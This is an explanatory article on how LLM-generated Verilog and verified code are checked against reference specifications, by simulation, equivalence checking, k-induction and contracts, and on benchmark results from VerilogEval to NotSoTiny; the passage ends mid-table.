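# AI-generated hardware and low-level code checked against reference specifications

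## Reference specifications and how output is checked against them

Large language models now write descriptions of digital circuits as well as ordinary programs. Researchers have used them to produce adders, floating-point units, whole processors and low-level code that comes with a mathematical proof. Work of this kind often has an exact right answer, and a *reference specification* is whatever supplies that answer. The specification may be an older design that engineers already trust, a program in C, a published standard (such as IEEE 754 for floating-point arithmetic or the definition of a processor's instruction set), or a list of formal properties.

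Passing a check establishes some properties of a circuit and leaves the others to the person or AI that wrote it. Which properties the check establishes depends on how the tool compares the circuit with the specification and on how much the specification defines.

Chip companies were spending heavily on verification long before language models arrived. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, cite estimates that verification takes 60–70% of the cost and time of developing a chip. At peak staffing, project teams average more than 14 verification engineers to about 12 designers, and the designers spend about half their time on verification too. Companies invest this much because a mistake in finished silicon can mean manufacturing the chip again.

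### Circuits as text

Engineers usually describe a digital circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), by specifying the registers that store bits and the logic that updates those registers on each clock tick. They mostly write RTL in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. A synthesis program turns the RTL into a network of logic gates, other tools place and wire the gates, and a factory makes the chip.

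Here is a complete Verilog design. It counts the ones in a 3-bit input `x` and gives the count as a 2-bit output `y`.

```
module ones(input [2:0] x, output [1:0] y);
  assign y = x[0] + x[1] + x[2];
endmodule
```

It looks like a program, but nothing in it runs from top to bottom. The `assign` line describes a permanent connection: whenever a bit of `x` changes, `y` follows. A second designer could build the same thing from individual gates, where `^` is exclusive-or (XOR, true when its two inputs differ), `&` is AND and `|` is OR:

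```
assign y[0] = x[0] ^ x[1] ^ x[2];
assign y[1] = (x[0] & x[1]) | (x[0] & x[2]) | (x[1] & x[2]);
```

Suppose a language model writes the gate version and drops the last term, `x[1] & x[2]`. The table lists the bits of `x` in the order `x[2] x[1] x[0]`.

| Input | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 |
| 001 | 01 | 01 |
| 010 | 01 | 01 |
| 011 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 01 | 01 |
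| 101 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 10 | **00** |
| 111 | 11 | 11 |

The faulty circuit is wrong on one of its eight possible inputs. A circuit with this interface could assign any of four outputs to each input, so there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ functions it could compute, and exactly one of them counts the ones in the input. A check can be thought of as a filter on these functions.

### Simulation on chosen inputs

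The oldest check is to simulate the circuit in software. An engineer writes a *testbench*, code that feeds chosen inputs to the simulated design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. The expected outputs usually come from a *reference model*, a trusted design or program whose behaviour defines the correct outputs. Many papers call it the golden model.

A sensible-looking testbench for the ones counter would try one input for each possible count: 000, 001, 011 and 111. The faulty circuit passes all four tests. The testbench doesn't check the other four inputs, each of which could produce any of four outputs, so $4^4 = 256$ different functions would pass.

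With only eight inputs, engineers can test them all. A circuit that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Exhaustive testing is even harder if the circuit has memory, because the output then depends on the whole sequence of past inputs. Engineers therefore use random inputs and coverage metrics, which record how much of the design the tests have exercised. Zheng and colleagues point out that no single coverage metric can establish that verification is complete.

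*VeriInteresting* (Collini, Hennessee and colleagues, 2026) describes simulation as the most common protocol among benchmarks for models that write Verilog, and notes that it may miss corner cases. A mismatch in simulation is solid evidence because it comes with a concrete input on which the design and the reference disagree, but a pass guarantees agreement only on the inputs tested.

### Equivalence checking with a miter

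Equivalence checking covers every input without running through them one by one. It needs a second design as the reference, and it joins the two into a single circuit called a *miter*. *Towards Equivalence Checking of Classical Circuits Using Quantum Computing* (2024) gives the standard construction. Both designs receive the same inputs. An XOR gate compares each pair of matching outputs and gives 1 if they differ. An OR gate combines the XOR results, so the miter's single output is 1 exactly when at least one pair differs. One command in the open-source tool Yosys builds this circuit, and its manual page, YosysHQ's *miter*, calls the trusted design "gold", the other design "gate" and the output "trigger".

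The tool must now determine whether any input can make the trigger 1. This is an instance of Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The tool mechanically translates each gate into conditions called *clauses*. An AND gate with inputs $a$ and $b$ and output $c$ needs three: $a$ or not-$c$; $b$ or not-$c$; and not-$a$ or not-$b$ or $c$. The tool then adds a clause that forces the trigger to 1 and passes all the clauses to a SAT solver.

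For the faulty ones counter, the solver returns the input 110, a *counterexample* that an engineer can replay in simulation. The low output bits always match, and the high bits differ only when `x[1]` and `x[2]` are 1 and `x[0]` is 0. For the correct gate version, the solver reports that the clauses are unsatisfiable, so no input triggers the miter and the two circuits compute the same function, the only one of the 65,536 that passes this check.

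An "unsatisfiable" result comes with no input to replay, but solvers can log their reasoning as evidence for it. Those described in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) record the clauses they deduce, ending with an empty clause, which is a contradiction, and a separate program can check the log. They can also return a third result, "unknown", when a bounded search fails to settle the question.

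That third result matters in practice because nobody knows a polynomial-time method for SAT, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the stronger conjecture that 3-SAT, the version with at most three terms per clause, needs exponential time. Its proof is formalized in the proof assistant Lean. An OpenAI model found another algorithm, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives its running time as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, which still grows faster than any polynomial.

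The difficulty of a miter depends heavily on how similar the two designs are internally. If both contain the same intermediate signals, the solver can match those and work outwards from them. Synthesis tools rearrange logic to make it smaller or faster, which destroys these matching points without changing the function. Arithmetic circuits are also hard because they contain many XOR gates, and the solver can't determine an XOR gate's output until it knows both inputs. For an AND gate, a single 0 input is enough. In *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026) restructured miters before solving so that matching parts lined up and the XOR relations were explicit, without changing the functions the circuits computed. With a one-hour limit per problem, this raised the number of problems solved from 1,530 to 1,723 for the solver CaDiCaL, and from 373 to 996 for CSAT, a weaker solver.

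### Circuits with memory

The three bits now arrive one at a time on a single wire `b`. The circuit has to store information between clock ticks, so it gets two 2-bit registers, both starting at 0. Register `p` holds how many bits of the current group have already arrived, and `c` holds how many of those were ones.

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (p >= 2) begin p <= 0;     c <= 0;     end
  else        begin p <= p + 1; c <= c + b; end
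assign y = c + b;   // the answer, valid when p is 2
```

The first line means "at every tick of the clock". The contents of the registers are the circuit's *state*. This circuit has 16 conceivable states and can reach six of them from its starting point.

A miter still works for such designs, but its output must stay at 0 in every clock cycle. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) describes this condition for a circuit and an identical copy that start in the same state and receive the same inputs. The number of cycles is unlimited, so they can't all be written out in a SAT formula, which is finite.

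*Bounded model checking* deals with this by checking only a fixed number of cycles, say 100. The tool makes one copy of the circuit's logic per cycle and feeds the register values from each copy into the next. Clarke, Biere and colleagues (2001) describe encoding the behaviour over this finite interval as a formula and giving it to a solver. Any solution the solver finds translates directly into a faulty run. If there is no solution, the design is free of that fault for the first 100 cycles, but the fault could still appear later, so a circuit with a hidden counter that corrupts the output on its thousandth cycle would pass.

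To get from 100 cycles to all of them, tools use *k-induction*. It has two parts, and both must succeed:

1. The base case: the property holds for the first $k$ cycles after the start. This is a bounded check.
2. The induction step: whenever the property has held for $k$ cycles in a row, starting from any state whatever, it also holds in the next cycle.

The claim that `c` never holds the value 3 is true, because the circuit clears `c` before the third bit could enter it. With $k = 1$ the induction step still fails. The solver starts from `p` = 1 and `c` = 2, sends in a one, and `c` becomes 3. The circuit can never reach that starting state from reset, since `c` cannot count two ones when only one bit has arrived, but the induction step doesn't exclude unreachable states. With $k = 2$ it fails again, because the solver can start a cycle earlier, at `p` = 0 and `c` = 1. With $k = 3$ the solver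 finds no counterexample, because every return to `p` = 0 also clears `c`, so no state leads to `p` = 0 and `c` = 1. The induction step and the base case then both hold, which proves the claim for every cycle.

An engineer can also add a second property, that `c` is never greater than `p`. This rules out the unreachable states directly, and the tool can then prove both properties with $k = 1$. *Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (2024) calls such added properties helper assertions.

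The size of $k$ needed for a proof is a poor guide to how complicated the design is. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) uses a ring of three registers in which a single 1 circulates. The property "exactly one register is 1" describes the three reachable states and no others, so ordinary induction, $k = 1$, is enough. The demonstration circuit in *Getting Started*, the tutorial for the open-source checking tool SymbiYosys, is a 6-bit counter that goes from 0 to 15 and starts over. The property to prove is that the counter stays below 32, which is obviously true. But the unreachable values 16 to 31 also satisfy the property, and a run that starts at 16 satisfies it for 16 cycles before reaching 32. The induction step therefore fails for every $k$ up to 16 and succeeds at 17.

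In some designs no $k$ is enough, because unreachable good states form a loop that a run can circle any number of times before entering a bad state. Sheeran and colleagues solve this by requiring all the states in a run to differ. Since a finite circuit has finitely many states, the procedure must then end in a proof or an error trace, at least in principle. They concede that some deep systems will require more depth than is practical, though most of the examples they had tried needed fairly little.

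In a proof by induction, a failed base case reveals a real bug, with a trace that starts from reset, according to YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs*. A failed induction step means only that the tool could not complete the proof, and its trace may start from a state that the circuit never enters.

It is also possible to make the reverse mistake and run the induction step without checking the start. The Yosys command `equiv_induct` proves that two circuits will not diverge once they have given equal outputs for a set number of cycles, four by default. YosysHQ's *Equivalence checking* calls this a "weak definition" of equivalence and recommends simulation to gain confidence that the circuits match at the start. Two one-bit memories that each hold their starting value forever satisfy this definition even if one starts at 0 and the other at 1, so that they never match.

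### Model checking of assertions

Often there is no second design to compare with, so engineers write down individual facts that should hold, called *assertions*, and a *model checker* searches the circuit's reachable states for a violation. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well language models write such assertions, describes the search as a walk through a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are clock ticks. The checker either returns a trace that ends in a violation or proves that the assertion holds in every reachable state. Many checkers use the SAT methods just described, including bounded checks and k-induction. Equivalence checking is a special case of model checking. For example, Yosys can add a single assertion to a miter, stating that its trigger stays low.

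For the original ones counter, a natural assertion is that the lowest output bit equals the XOR of the three inputs, so it is 1 when the number of ones is odd. A model checker proves this for all eight input combinations, but it also proves it for the faulty circuit, whose mistake is in the other output bit. The assertion does not constrain that bit for any of the eight combinations, so $2^8 = 256$ functions satisfy it.

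That is the same number that passed the four simulation tests, because the tests fix the whole output on half the inputs and the assertion fixes half the output on all of them. By this count, proving the assertion formally is no stronger a check than passing the four tests. Applying both checks leaves 16 functions, including the one the faulty circuit computes.

An assertion can also exclude nothing, which makes it *vacuous* as a specification. For example, "The output is at most 3" is true of every 2-bit number, so all 65,536 functions satisfy it and any model checker will prove it immediately. A specification that excludes some functions but still allows unwanted ones is *weak*.

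A check can also lose strength through *assumptions*, which restrict the inputs and states that the checker considers. YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* defines an assertion as something the solver tries to make false, and an assumption as something that is true in every trace the solver generates. Engineers need assumptions because a circuit may work correctly only if the circuits around it do. But if someone assumes that the input 110 never occurs, the faulty ones counter, whose only bug is on that input, passes full equivalence checking against the correct one. This is fine if the surrounding hardware never sends 110, but otherwise the assumption hides the bug.

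### Proof of a program's contract

For software, the specification can be written next to the code as a *contract*, which states what a program may assume when it starts (the precondition) and what it must guarantee when it finishes (the postcondition). A *verifier* accepts the program only if it can prove that every run that meets the precondition ends in a state that meets the postcondition. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus verifies Rust programs, and Lean is a proof assistant in which people write both programs and mathematics.

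Suppose a program counts the ones in a list of three bits by looping through them and adding each to a total `r`. Its precondition is that the list has three entries, and its postcondition is that `r` equals the number of ones in the list. A verifier can prove the postcondition without running the program, but it needs a loop *invariant*, a statement that is true before and after every pass. Here the invariant is that after `i` bits, `r` equals the number of ones among the first `i`. The verifier must prove that the invariant holds before the first pass, when `i` and `r` are both 0, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop stops at `i` = 3. Dafny also requires a proof that the loop stops, which it does here because the number of bits left shrinks on every pass.

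This is again a proof by induction, and the invariant plays the same role as "`c` is never greater than `p`" did for the serial circuit. Dafny and Verus turn the obligations into formulas and send them to an automatic solver. In Lean, a person, a language model or a built-in procedure constructs the proof, and a small core program checks each step. Either way, the result covers lists of any length, provided the contract does, and doesn't depend on a bound on the number of passes.

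Successful verification guarantees only what the contract states. If the postcondition were only "`r` is between 0 and 3", the verifier would accept a program that always returns 0. This bound is weak but not vacuous, because a program's integers can exceed 3, while the circuit's two output wires cannot represent a larger number. Preconditions carry the same danger as assumptions in hardware. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program satisfies the contract.

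### The set of implementations a specification accepts

It helps to put the ones counter's specifications side by side and to count, for each, the functions it accepts.

| Specification | Functions accepted | Does the faulty circuit pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Output is at most 3 | 65,536 | Yes |
| Output is 0 exactly when the input is 000 | 2,187 | No |
| Correct on 000, 001, 011 and 111 | 256 | Yes |
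| Lowest output bit correct on every input | 256 | Yes |
| Both of the previous two | 16 | Yes |
| Equal to the reference, except that any output will do for 111 | 4 | No |
| Equal to the reference | 1 | No |

A *complete* specification determines every output for every input. A reference model is normally complete, and so is a postcondition that defines the exact result. A *partial* specification defines only some properties of the output. Tools can check code against either kind, by proof or by testing a sample of inputs.

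The second row shows why the size of the accepted set is only a rough guide to how well a check catches faults. "Output is 0 exactly when the input is 000" fixes one output and leaves three choices for each of the other seven, so it accepts $3^7 = 2{,}187$ functions. That is more than eight times as many as the four tests accept, yet it catches this fault because the faulty circuit gives 0 for the input 110. A looser check can therefore catch a fault that a tighter one misses. Nobody knows in advance where a language model will make mistakes, which is the argument for using a complete reference wherever one exists.

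Reference models can also be partial. Designers sometimes leave an output undefined for an input that should never occur, as in the row with four functions. The Yosys miter command has an option that lets an undefined bit in the trusted design match any value in the design being checked.

More than one circuit can satisfy even a complete specification. The version with plus signs, the version with gates, a lookup table with eight entries, and a version with ten thousand extra gates whose results cancel out all compute the same function. They all pass equivalence checking, but they differ in area, speed and power consumption, which matter a great deal to whoever pays for the chip. Collini and colleagues note that a plausible-looking Verilog module may simulate correctly on its own and still violate timing constraints, a problem that surfaces only late in verification or in fabrication.

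The guarantee also assumes that the reference is correct. If the trusted design miscounts, equivalence checking will reject a correct circuit and accept one that miscounts in the same way. The guarantee depends on the checking tool too, which is software and has bugs. Zheng and colleagues make the broader point that assertions, tests, repairs and proofs written by language models can each pass the available checks without capturing what the designer wanted.

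## Benchmarks scored by simulation

VerilogEval, which a team at NVIDIA released in 2023, became the usual benchmark for comparing how well language models write RTL. It scores an answer by simulating it alongside a reference solution. RTLLM, CVDP and ChipBench use longer or more varied problems but still rely mainly on simulation.

### VerilogEval

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) uses 156 problems from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog through exercises and marks the answers. The problems range from simple wiring to finite-state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of states. Each answer is a single self-contained module, so the benchmark doesn't test the nesting of modules inside other modules that real chip designs use.

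Many HDLBits exercises depend on pictures, so the team produced text descriptions in two ways. For the human-written set, they converted all 156 problems by hand, turning circuit diagrams into sentences and state diagrams into lists of transitions, a format ChatGPT had suggested. For the machine-written set, they had GPT-3.5 write descriptions from the reference code. They kept a description only if the model could then produce at least one passing solution from it, which left 143 problems. The machine-written set is easier because of this filter and because its descriptions often follow the code line by line.

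To mark an answer, a testbench sends the same inputs to the generated module and the reference solution in Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator. Some inputs are patterns that the team chose by hand. The rest are random and run from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones. An answer fails if any of its outputs differ from those of the reference solution. NVlabs, the NVIDIA research group that hosts the code, shows an example run that marks 3,120 answers, or 20 per problem, in 32 seconds. Liu and colleagues found that comparing the text of the two solutions with BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, did not clearly separate correct answers from wrong ones.

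### The pass@k score

A language model usually gives a different answer each time, so researchers draw several samples per problem. If $c$ of $n$ samples pass, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ samples passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ samples in which every sample fails. Suppose 3 of 10 samples pass. For $k = 1$ the fraction is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For $k = 5$ there are 252 ways to choose five samples and 21 ways to choose five of the seven failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems.

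The formula above is unbiased, whereas taking 0.3 as the chance of success and computing $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$ gives an estimate that is too low on average.

A pass@5 of 0.92 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right. On a benchmark, the testbench does this. An engineer with a new design needs their own check, and trying five answers instead of one makes it more likely that a wrong answer passes it.

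### The 2023 results and version 2

In 2023, GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 43.5% on the human-written descriptions and 60.0% on the machine-written ones, compared with 26.7% and 46.7% for GPT-3.5. With ten tries per problem, GPT-4's score on the human-written descriptions rose to 58.9%.

A year later, *Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) kept the 156 problems, revised the descriptions or tests of 14, and changed how the problems are presented to the model. Version 1 tested code completion by giving the model the first lines of a module, with its inputs and outputs, to continue. Version 2 adds specification-to-RTL tasks, in which the model reads a question and writes the whole module. It also allows up to three worked examples in the prompt (*in-context examples*) and includes a script that sorts failures by searching the simulator's output for keywords. Version 2 no longer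 supports the machine-written descriptions (*EstRTL*, 2026).

GPT-4o scored highest on the new tasks, at about 63%. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B reached 58%, and RTL-Coder, a far smaller model specialized in RTL, scored 34%. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4's score on specification-to-RTL tasks from 32% to 51%.

Problem 9 is the 3-bit ones counter used as an example above. On the completion version, Llama 3 70B failed it in all 20 attempts because it tried to use a clock that the circuit doesn't have. With one worked example in the prompt, it passed 13 times. But the same example cut its pass rate to 5% on a problem that asks for eight one-bit registers, partly because the model left off the keyword `endmodule`. With the example, the newer Llama 3.1 70B passed Problem 9 in 15 of 20 attempts. Its other five answers compiled but contained wrong Boolean expressions, which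 the simulation caught. So a VerilogEval score measures knowledge of both circuits and Verilog syntax, and the failure classes help separate the two.

### RTLLM, CVDP and ChipBench

| Benchmark | Task | Size | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Write one small module | 156 problems, about 16 lines of code each | Simulation against a reference solution |
| RTLLM | Write one module from a description | 30 designs, later 50, about 46 lines each | Simulation with a testbench |
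| CVDP | Write, change, reuse and debug RTL; write tests and assertions; answer questions | 783 problems in 13 categories | Hidden test programs, mostly simulation; text overlap or an AI judge for comprehension |
| ChipBench | Write modules, fix bugs, write reference models | 44 modules of about 62 lines, 89 bugs, 132 reference-model tasks | Simulation against a reference, with over 1,000 random inputs |

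RTLLM appeared in the same year as VerilogEval and used specification-to-RTL tasks from the start. Liu and colleagues credit it with also evaluating the circuits synthesized from the code, which VerilogEval does not do.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (CVDP; Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems for it, and 783 passed quality checks. Of these, 617 are single questions. The other 166 are meant for *agents*, systems in which a model can open files, run tools and revise its work. Models have no access to the test program that marks their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest on the single code-generation questions, at 34%. No model scored above 11% on writing the part of a testbench that checks whether an output is correct.

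*ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses modules, some of which contain other modules, from open-source processors and competition websites. The best single models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash, each scored 30.7%, an average that gives equal weight to three categories of very different sizes. Each solved a third of the problems overall. Language models did worse at writing reference models in Python, where the best average was 15.9%. That low score matters to anyone who hopes to have a language model write both the circuit and the reference that checks it.

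### Scores from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | VerilogEval, human-written | GPT-4 | 43.5% | One |
| 2024 | VerilogEval v2, specification-to-RTL | GPT-4o | 63% | One |
| 2024 | VerilogEval | MAGE, a multi-agent system | 95% | Many, with feedback |
| June 2025 | CVDP, single code-generation questions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | One |
| Early 2026 | ChipBench, writing modules | Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Flash | 30.7% | One |
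| March 2026 | CVDP, 302 RTL tasks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | One |
| June 2026 | VerilogEval, human-written | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.8% | One |
| November 2026 | CVDP, 302 RTL tasks | ChipArc with Kimi K3 | 60%, then 95% | First draft, then many with feedback |
| November 2026 | ChipBench, 43 module-writing tasks | ChipArc with Kimi K3 | 89% | Many, with feedback |

VerilogEval is saturated, meaning scores are now so high that it can hardly distinguish the best systems. Agents were the first to reach such scores. Pinckney and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting VerilogEval* that two similar agents, MAGE and VerilogCoder, had already solved the benchmark. Yu and colleagues report that MAGE scores above 95% on the older benchmarks, and they consider RTLLM saturated too. Researchers still use both benchmarks; *SpecLens* (September 2026), for example, tests its method on them.

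Single answers without feedback have since caught up. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drew ten answers per problem from each of a range of models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.8% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex 89.0%. Gemini 3 Pro passed only 64.4% of the time, but 29.3% of its answers had syntax errors and so could not be simulated. Together, 17 models solved 150 of the 156 problems.

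The same team argues that the remaining failures show a hard ceiling. They call a failure "unsolvable" if none of the model's ten answers to that problem passed, and conclude that more sampling won't help. Ten samples are too few to support this, because a model that solves a problem one time in ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. They also report that fine-tuning mostly teaches models to write code that compiles, since failures in simulation rise afterwards. But code that doesn't compile can't fail in simulation, so some rise is expected when more code compiles. In one of their comparisons, the share of answers that didn't compile fell by 32.7 percentage points, and most of that drop was matched by a 26.0-point rise in the pass rate, while simulation failures rose by only 6.7 points.

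Progress on CVDP is harder to judge because the headline numbers cover different tasks. The 34% from 2025 includes writing testbenches and assertions, which models did badly. Several 2026 papers, including *RTL-Interact* (2026), use a subset of 302 tasks in five categories that involve only writing and repairing RTL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 results average about 43% over those five categories, which is a fairer starting point. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde, March 2026) reported 58.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which corresponds to 177 of the 302 tasks. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the open model Kimi K3 solved 182 of the 302, or 60%, on its first draft.

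Their agent system then raised this to 286, or 95%. It also solved 89 of 92 tasks from CVDP's agent set and an average of 38 of the 43 ChipBench tasks whose tests and references worked. ChipBench had looked very hard at the start of the year. Agents are now close to saturating all of these sets, while the first-draft scores on CVDP still left plenty of room for improvement.

Tools alone aren't enough to get such results. With the basic agent that Yubeaton and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the agent tasks fell from 47.4% to 42.4%, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 34.1% to 21.7%. Many runs crashed. A stricter prompt, which made the model read every file and plan before editing, brought Gemini's score back to its original level. Gemini simulated its design far more often in successful runs than in failed ones.

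The ChipArc agent gets its feedback from the official tests. It can't read them, but it sees some of their output, revises the design for up to 18 rounds, starts again if that fails, and stops at the first pass. The score therefore counts the tasks on which some design eventually passed. This is a reasonable measure of how well an agent repairs code when good tests exist, but it is weaker evidence of correctness than a first-draft pass, because the search can end on a wrong design that happens to pass. *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting its system to the public specification and tests that the system writes itself, and uses the official testbench only to score the final design.

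Differences like this make published scores hard to compare. NVIDIA reports an average of 97.1% over nine CVDP categories for its model Nemotron 3 Ultra inside an agent called ACE-RTL, without defining the pass rate. In the agent's original paper, according to Wang and colleagues, a task counts as solved if any of five trials solves it, and each trial runs five processes in parallel for up to 30 rounds. The public CVDP leaderboard described in *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026) may help, because it shows how each entrant ran the evaluation and marks results that someone else has verified.

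### Training-data contamination

A benchmark is *contaminated* for a model if its problems or answers were in the model's training data. The model can then pass by recalling a solution instead of working it out, and simulation can't show which it did. VerilogEval is at risk of contamination because its problems come from a public teaching site, and anyone who has done the exercises can post their answers online.

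We can't infer the size of the effect from the lower scores on newer benchmarks. Yu and colleagues report that GPT-4o fell from about 65% on VerilogEval v2 and RTLLM v2 to 10% on ChipBench. But ChipBench's modules have nearly four times as much code as VerilogEval's and 14 times as many logic cells, so difficulty alone could explain the drop.

The most thorough remedy is to write new problems, as the CVDP engineers did. NVIDIA also left the reference solutions out of the public release. *GateTruth* (2026) calls this reasonable but points out that outsiders who want to audit the tests have no known correct design to start from. The protection also weakens with time, because the problems have been public since June 2025 and other people can publish solutions.

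Building problems from existing code takes less work than writing new code, but it gives less protection against a model having seen the answers in training. The ChipBench team wrote new descriptions by hand for modules whose code was already public. CVDP 1.1.0, released in June 2026, added 100 problems from more than 40 open-source repositories, with bugs planted by hand, according to Si2, the industry group that runs the leaderboard. The correct versions of such code remain online. Wang and colleagues used the original files as references for 46 bug-fixing tasks of this kind, and a model could already have seen those files.

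Developers can also filter benchmark problems out of the training data. NVIDIA did this for the synthetic RTL examples on which it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra. Those examples are a small addition to the 20 trillion tokens of pretraining text, which could also contain copies of solutions.

### Inputs outside the tests

Contamination aside, the rise from 43.5% to 90.8% on the human-written VerilogEval problems is good evidence that models have become better at writing small modules from a clear description, because both scores come from the same incomplete tests.

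A single pass is stronger evidence of correctness for a small circuit than for a large one. The faulty ones counter is wrong only on the input 110, and a test with 100 random inputs would miss that less than twice in a million runs. For a circuit this small, random simulation is almost as good as a proof. But if a fault appears only when a 32-bit input has one particular value, a test with 5,000 random inputs will find it about once in 860,000 runs.

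CVDP's problems are large enough that wrong designs can pass its tests. Wang and colleagues used reference designs and repeated simulation to check 448 designs that had passed the official tests, and found at least 31 to be wrong. CVDP runs each test program once, so when the inputs are random, the result can depend on which inputs are drawn. One of the wrong designs, a stopwatch, failed 21 of 40 repeat runs with different random seeds.

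## Benchmarks scored by equivalence checking

The stopwatch passed 19 of 40 repeat runs and failed the other 21, depending on which random inputs the simulator drew. Equivalence checking removes this randomness because it compares a generated design with the reference on every input. Several benchmarks have used it to score language models since 2025. Some of them also ran ordinary tests on the same answers, so we can measure how many designs pass the tests without matching the reference. However, equivalence checking can reject a correct design over a difference that doesn't matter.

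RealBench, NotSoTiny and RTL-BenchLS provide most of the evidence, but other benchmarks also use equivalence checking. FormalEval, a 2025 journal paper that Zheng and colleagues cover in their survey, compares designs with a reference by sequential equivalence checking, which handles circuits with memory. ChipVerilog requires a design to pass both a testbench and an equivalence check, according to *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026).

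### RealBench

*RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from four open-source designs: an SD card controller, an encoder and a decoder for the AES encryption standard, and the Hummingbirdv2 E203 processor. In the 60 module tasks, the model writes one module and the benchmark supplies correct versions of any modules inside it. In the four system tasks, the model writes a whole design, about 3,500 lines on average.

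The existing documentation for these designs wasn't detailed enough to build from, so the team wrote new specifications by hand. They wanted another engineer to be able to write the correct code from the specification alone. The specifications cover interfaces, diagrams, corner cases and the reset signal. They average 197 lines per module, compared with about 6 in the original VerilogEval.

Each module goes through two checks. The first is a testbench with 100% line coverage, meaning the tests run every line of the reference code. This can leave most inputs untested, since any single input runs every line of the 3-bit ones counter. The second is a formal check, in which Yosys turns the generated design and the reference into networks of gates and JasperGold, a commercial tool, checks whether the two are equivalent.

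Jin and colleagues ran their formal check on GPT-4-Turbo's answers to RTLLM, an older benchmark, and 44.2% of the answers that had passed RTLLM's testbenches failed it. If all of those answers are wrong, the model's true score on RTLLM is about 29% instead of 51.3%. But the researchers consider the short descriptions in older benchmarks insufficient to specify what a circuit should do, so some of the rejected designs may fit the description and still differ from the reference.

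On RealBench, OpenAI's o1-preview produced equivalent designs for 8 of the 60 modules (13.3%), and no model passed any of the system tasks. Many of o1-preview's modules failed because they didn't compile, with only 28% having valid syntax. Among modules that contain no other modules, it solved half of those with memory but no state machine, a third of those without memory, and none of those with a state machine.

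Later results are higher than these scores. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL*, measured 19.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.0% for GPT-5 on the module tasks. Most of GPT-5's answers did not compile. They also built an agent system that divides the specification into sections and gives the model only those relevant to the code it is writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 45.0% with this system.

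Lyu and colleagues scored all these answers with testbenches alone, so their figures aren't comparable with the 13.3%, which counts only answers that passed equivalence checking. Their agent also debugged its designs against the same testbenches used to score them. Without the debugging and the index of specification sections, it scored 20.0%, about the same as the model on its own.

### NotSoTiny

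Tiny Tapeout is a programme that accepts small open-source circuits and manufactures them together in shared runs. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) turns 1,572 projects from seven of these runs into fill-in tasks. Each task removes the code of one module and shows the model the rest of the design. The model gets no description of the missing module, so it must infer the module's function from the surrounding code.

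The benchmark has 1,114 tasks, and the missing modules average 118 lines. Tiny Tapeout has two to five new runs a year, and the team plans to add the new designs and drop older ones so that some tasks are always more recent than a model's training data.

Tiny Tapeout requires very little of its testbenches, and many of them check little. For three models the team examined, 95–97% of the code that compiled also passed the project's own tests. The median project's tests reached 67% code coverage but contained only one assertion. Coverage alone is not enough, because a test without assertions can run the whole design and still pass whatever the output is. Only about 26% of projects had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

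The team therefore scored the models by equivalence with the original module:

| Model | Compiled | Equivalent to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, 480B parameters | 86.8% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 20.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 76.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B parameters | 62.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | 13.7% | 3.5% |

All the tested models have open weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

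### The gap between passing tests and being equivalent

The next table puts the measurements together. The last column gives the share of test-passing answers that the equivalence check did not accept.

| Benchmark | Model | Passed the tests | Equivalent | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM | GPT-4-Turbo | 51.3% | about 29% | 44% |
| RealBench modules | GPT-4-Turbo | 9.4% | 4.4% | 53% |
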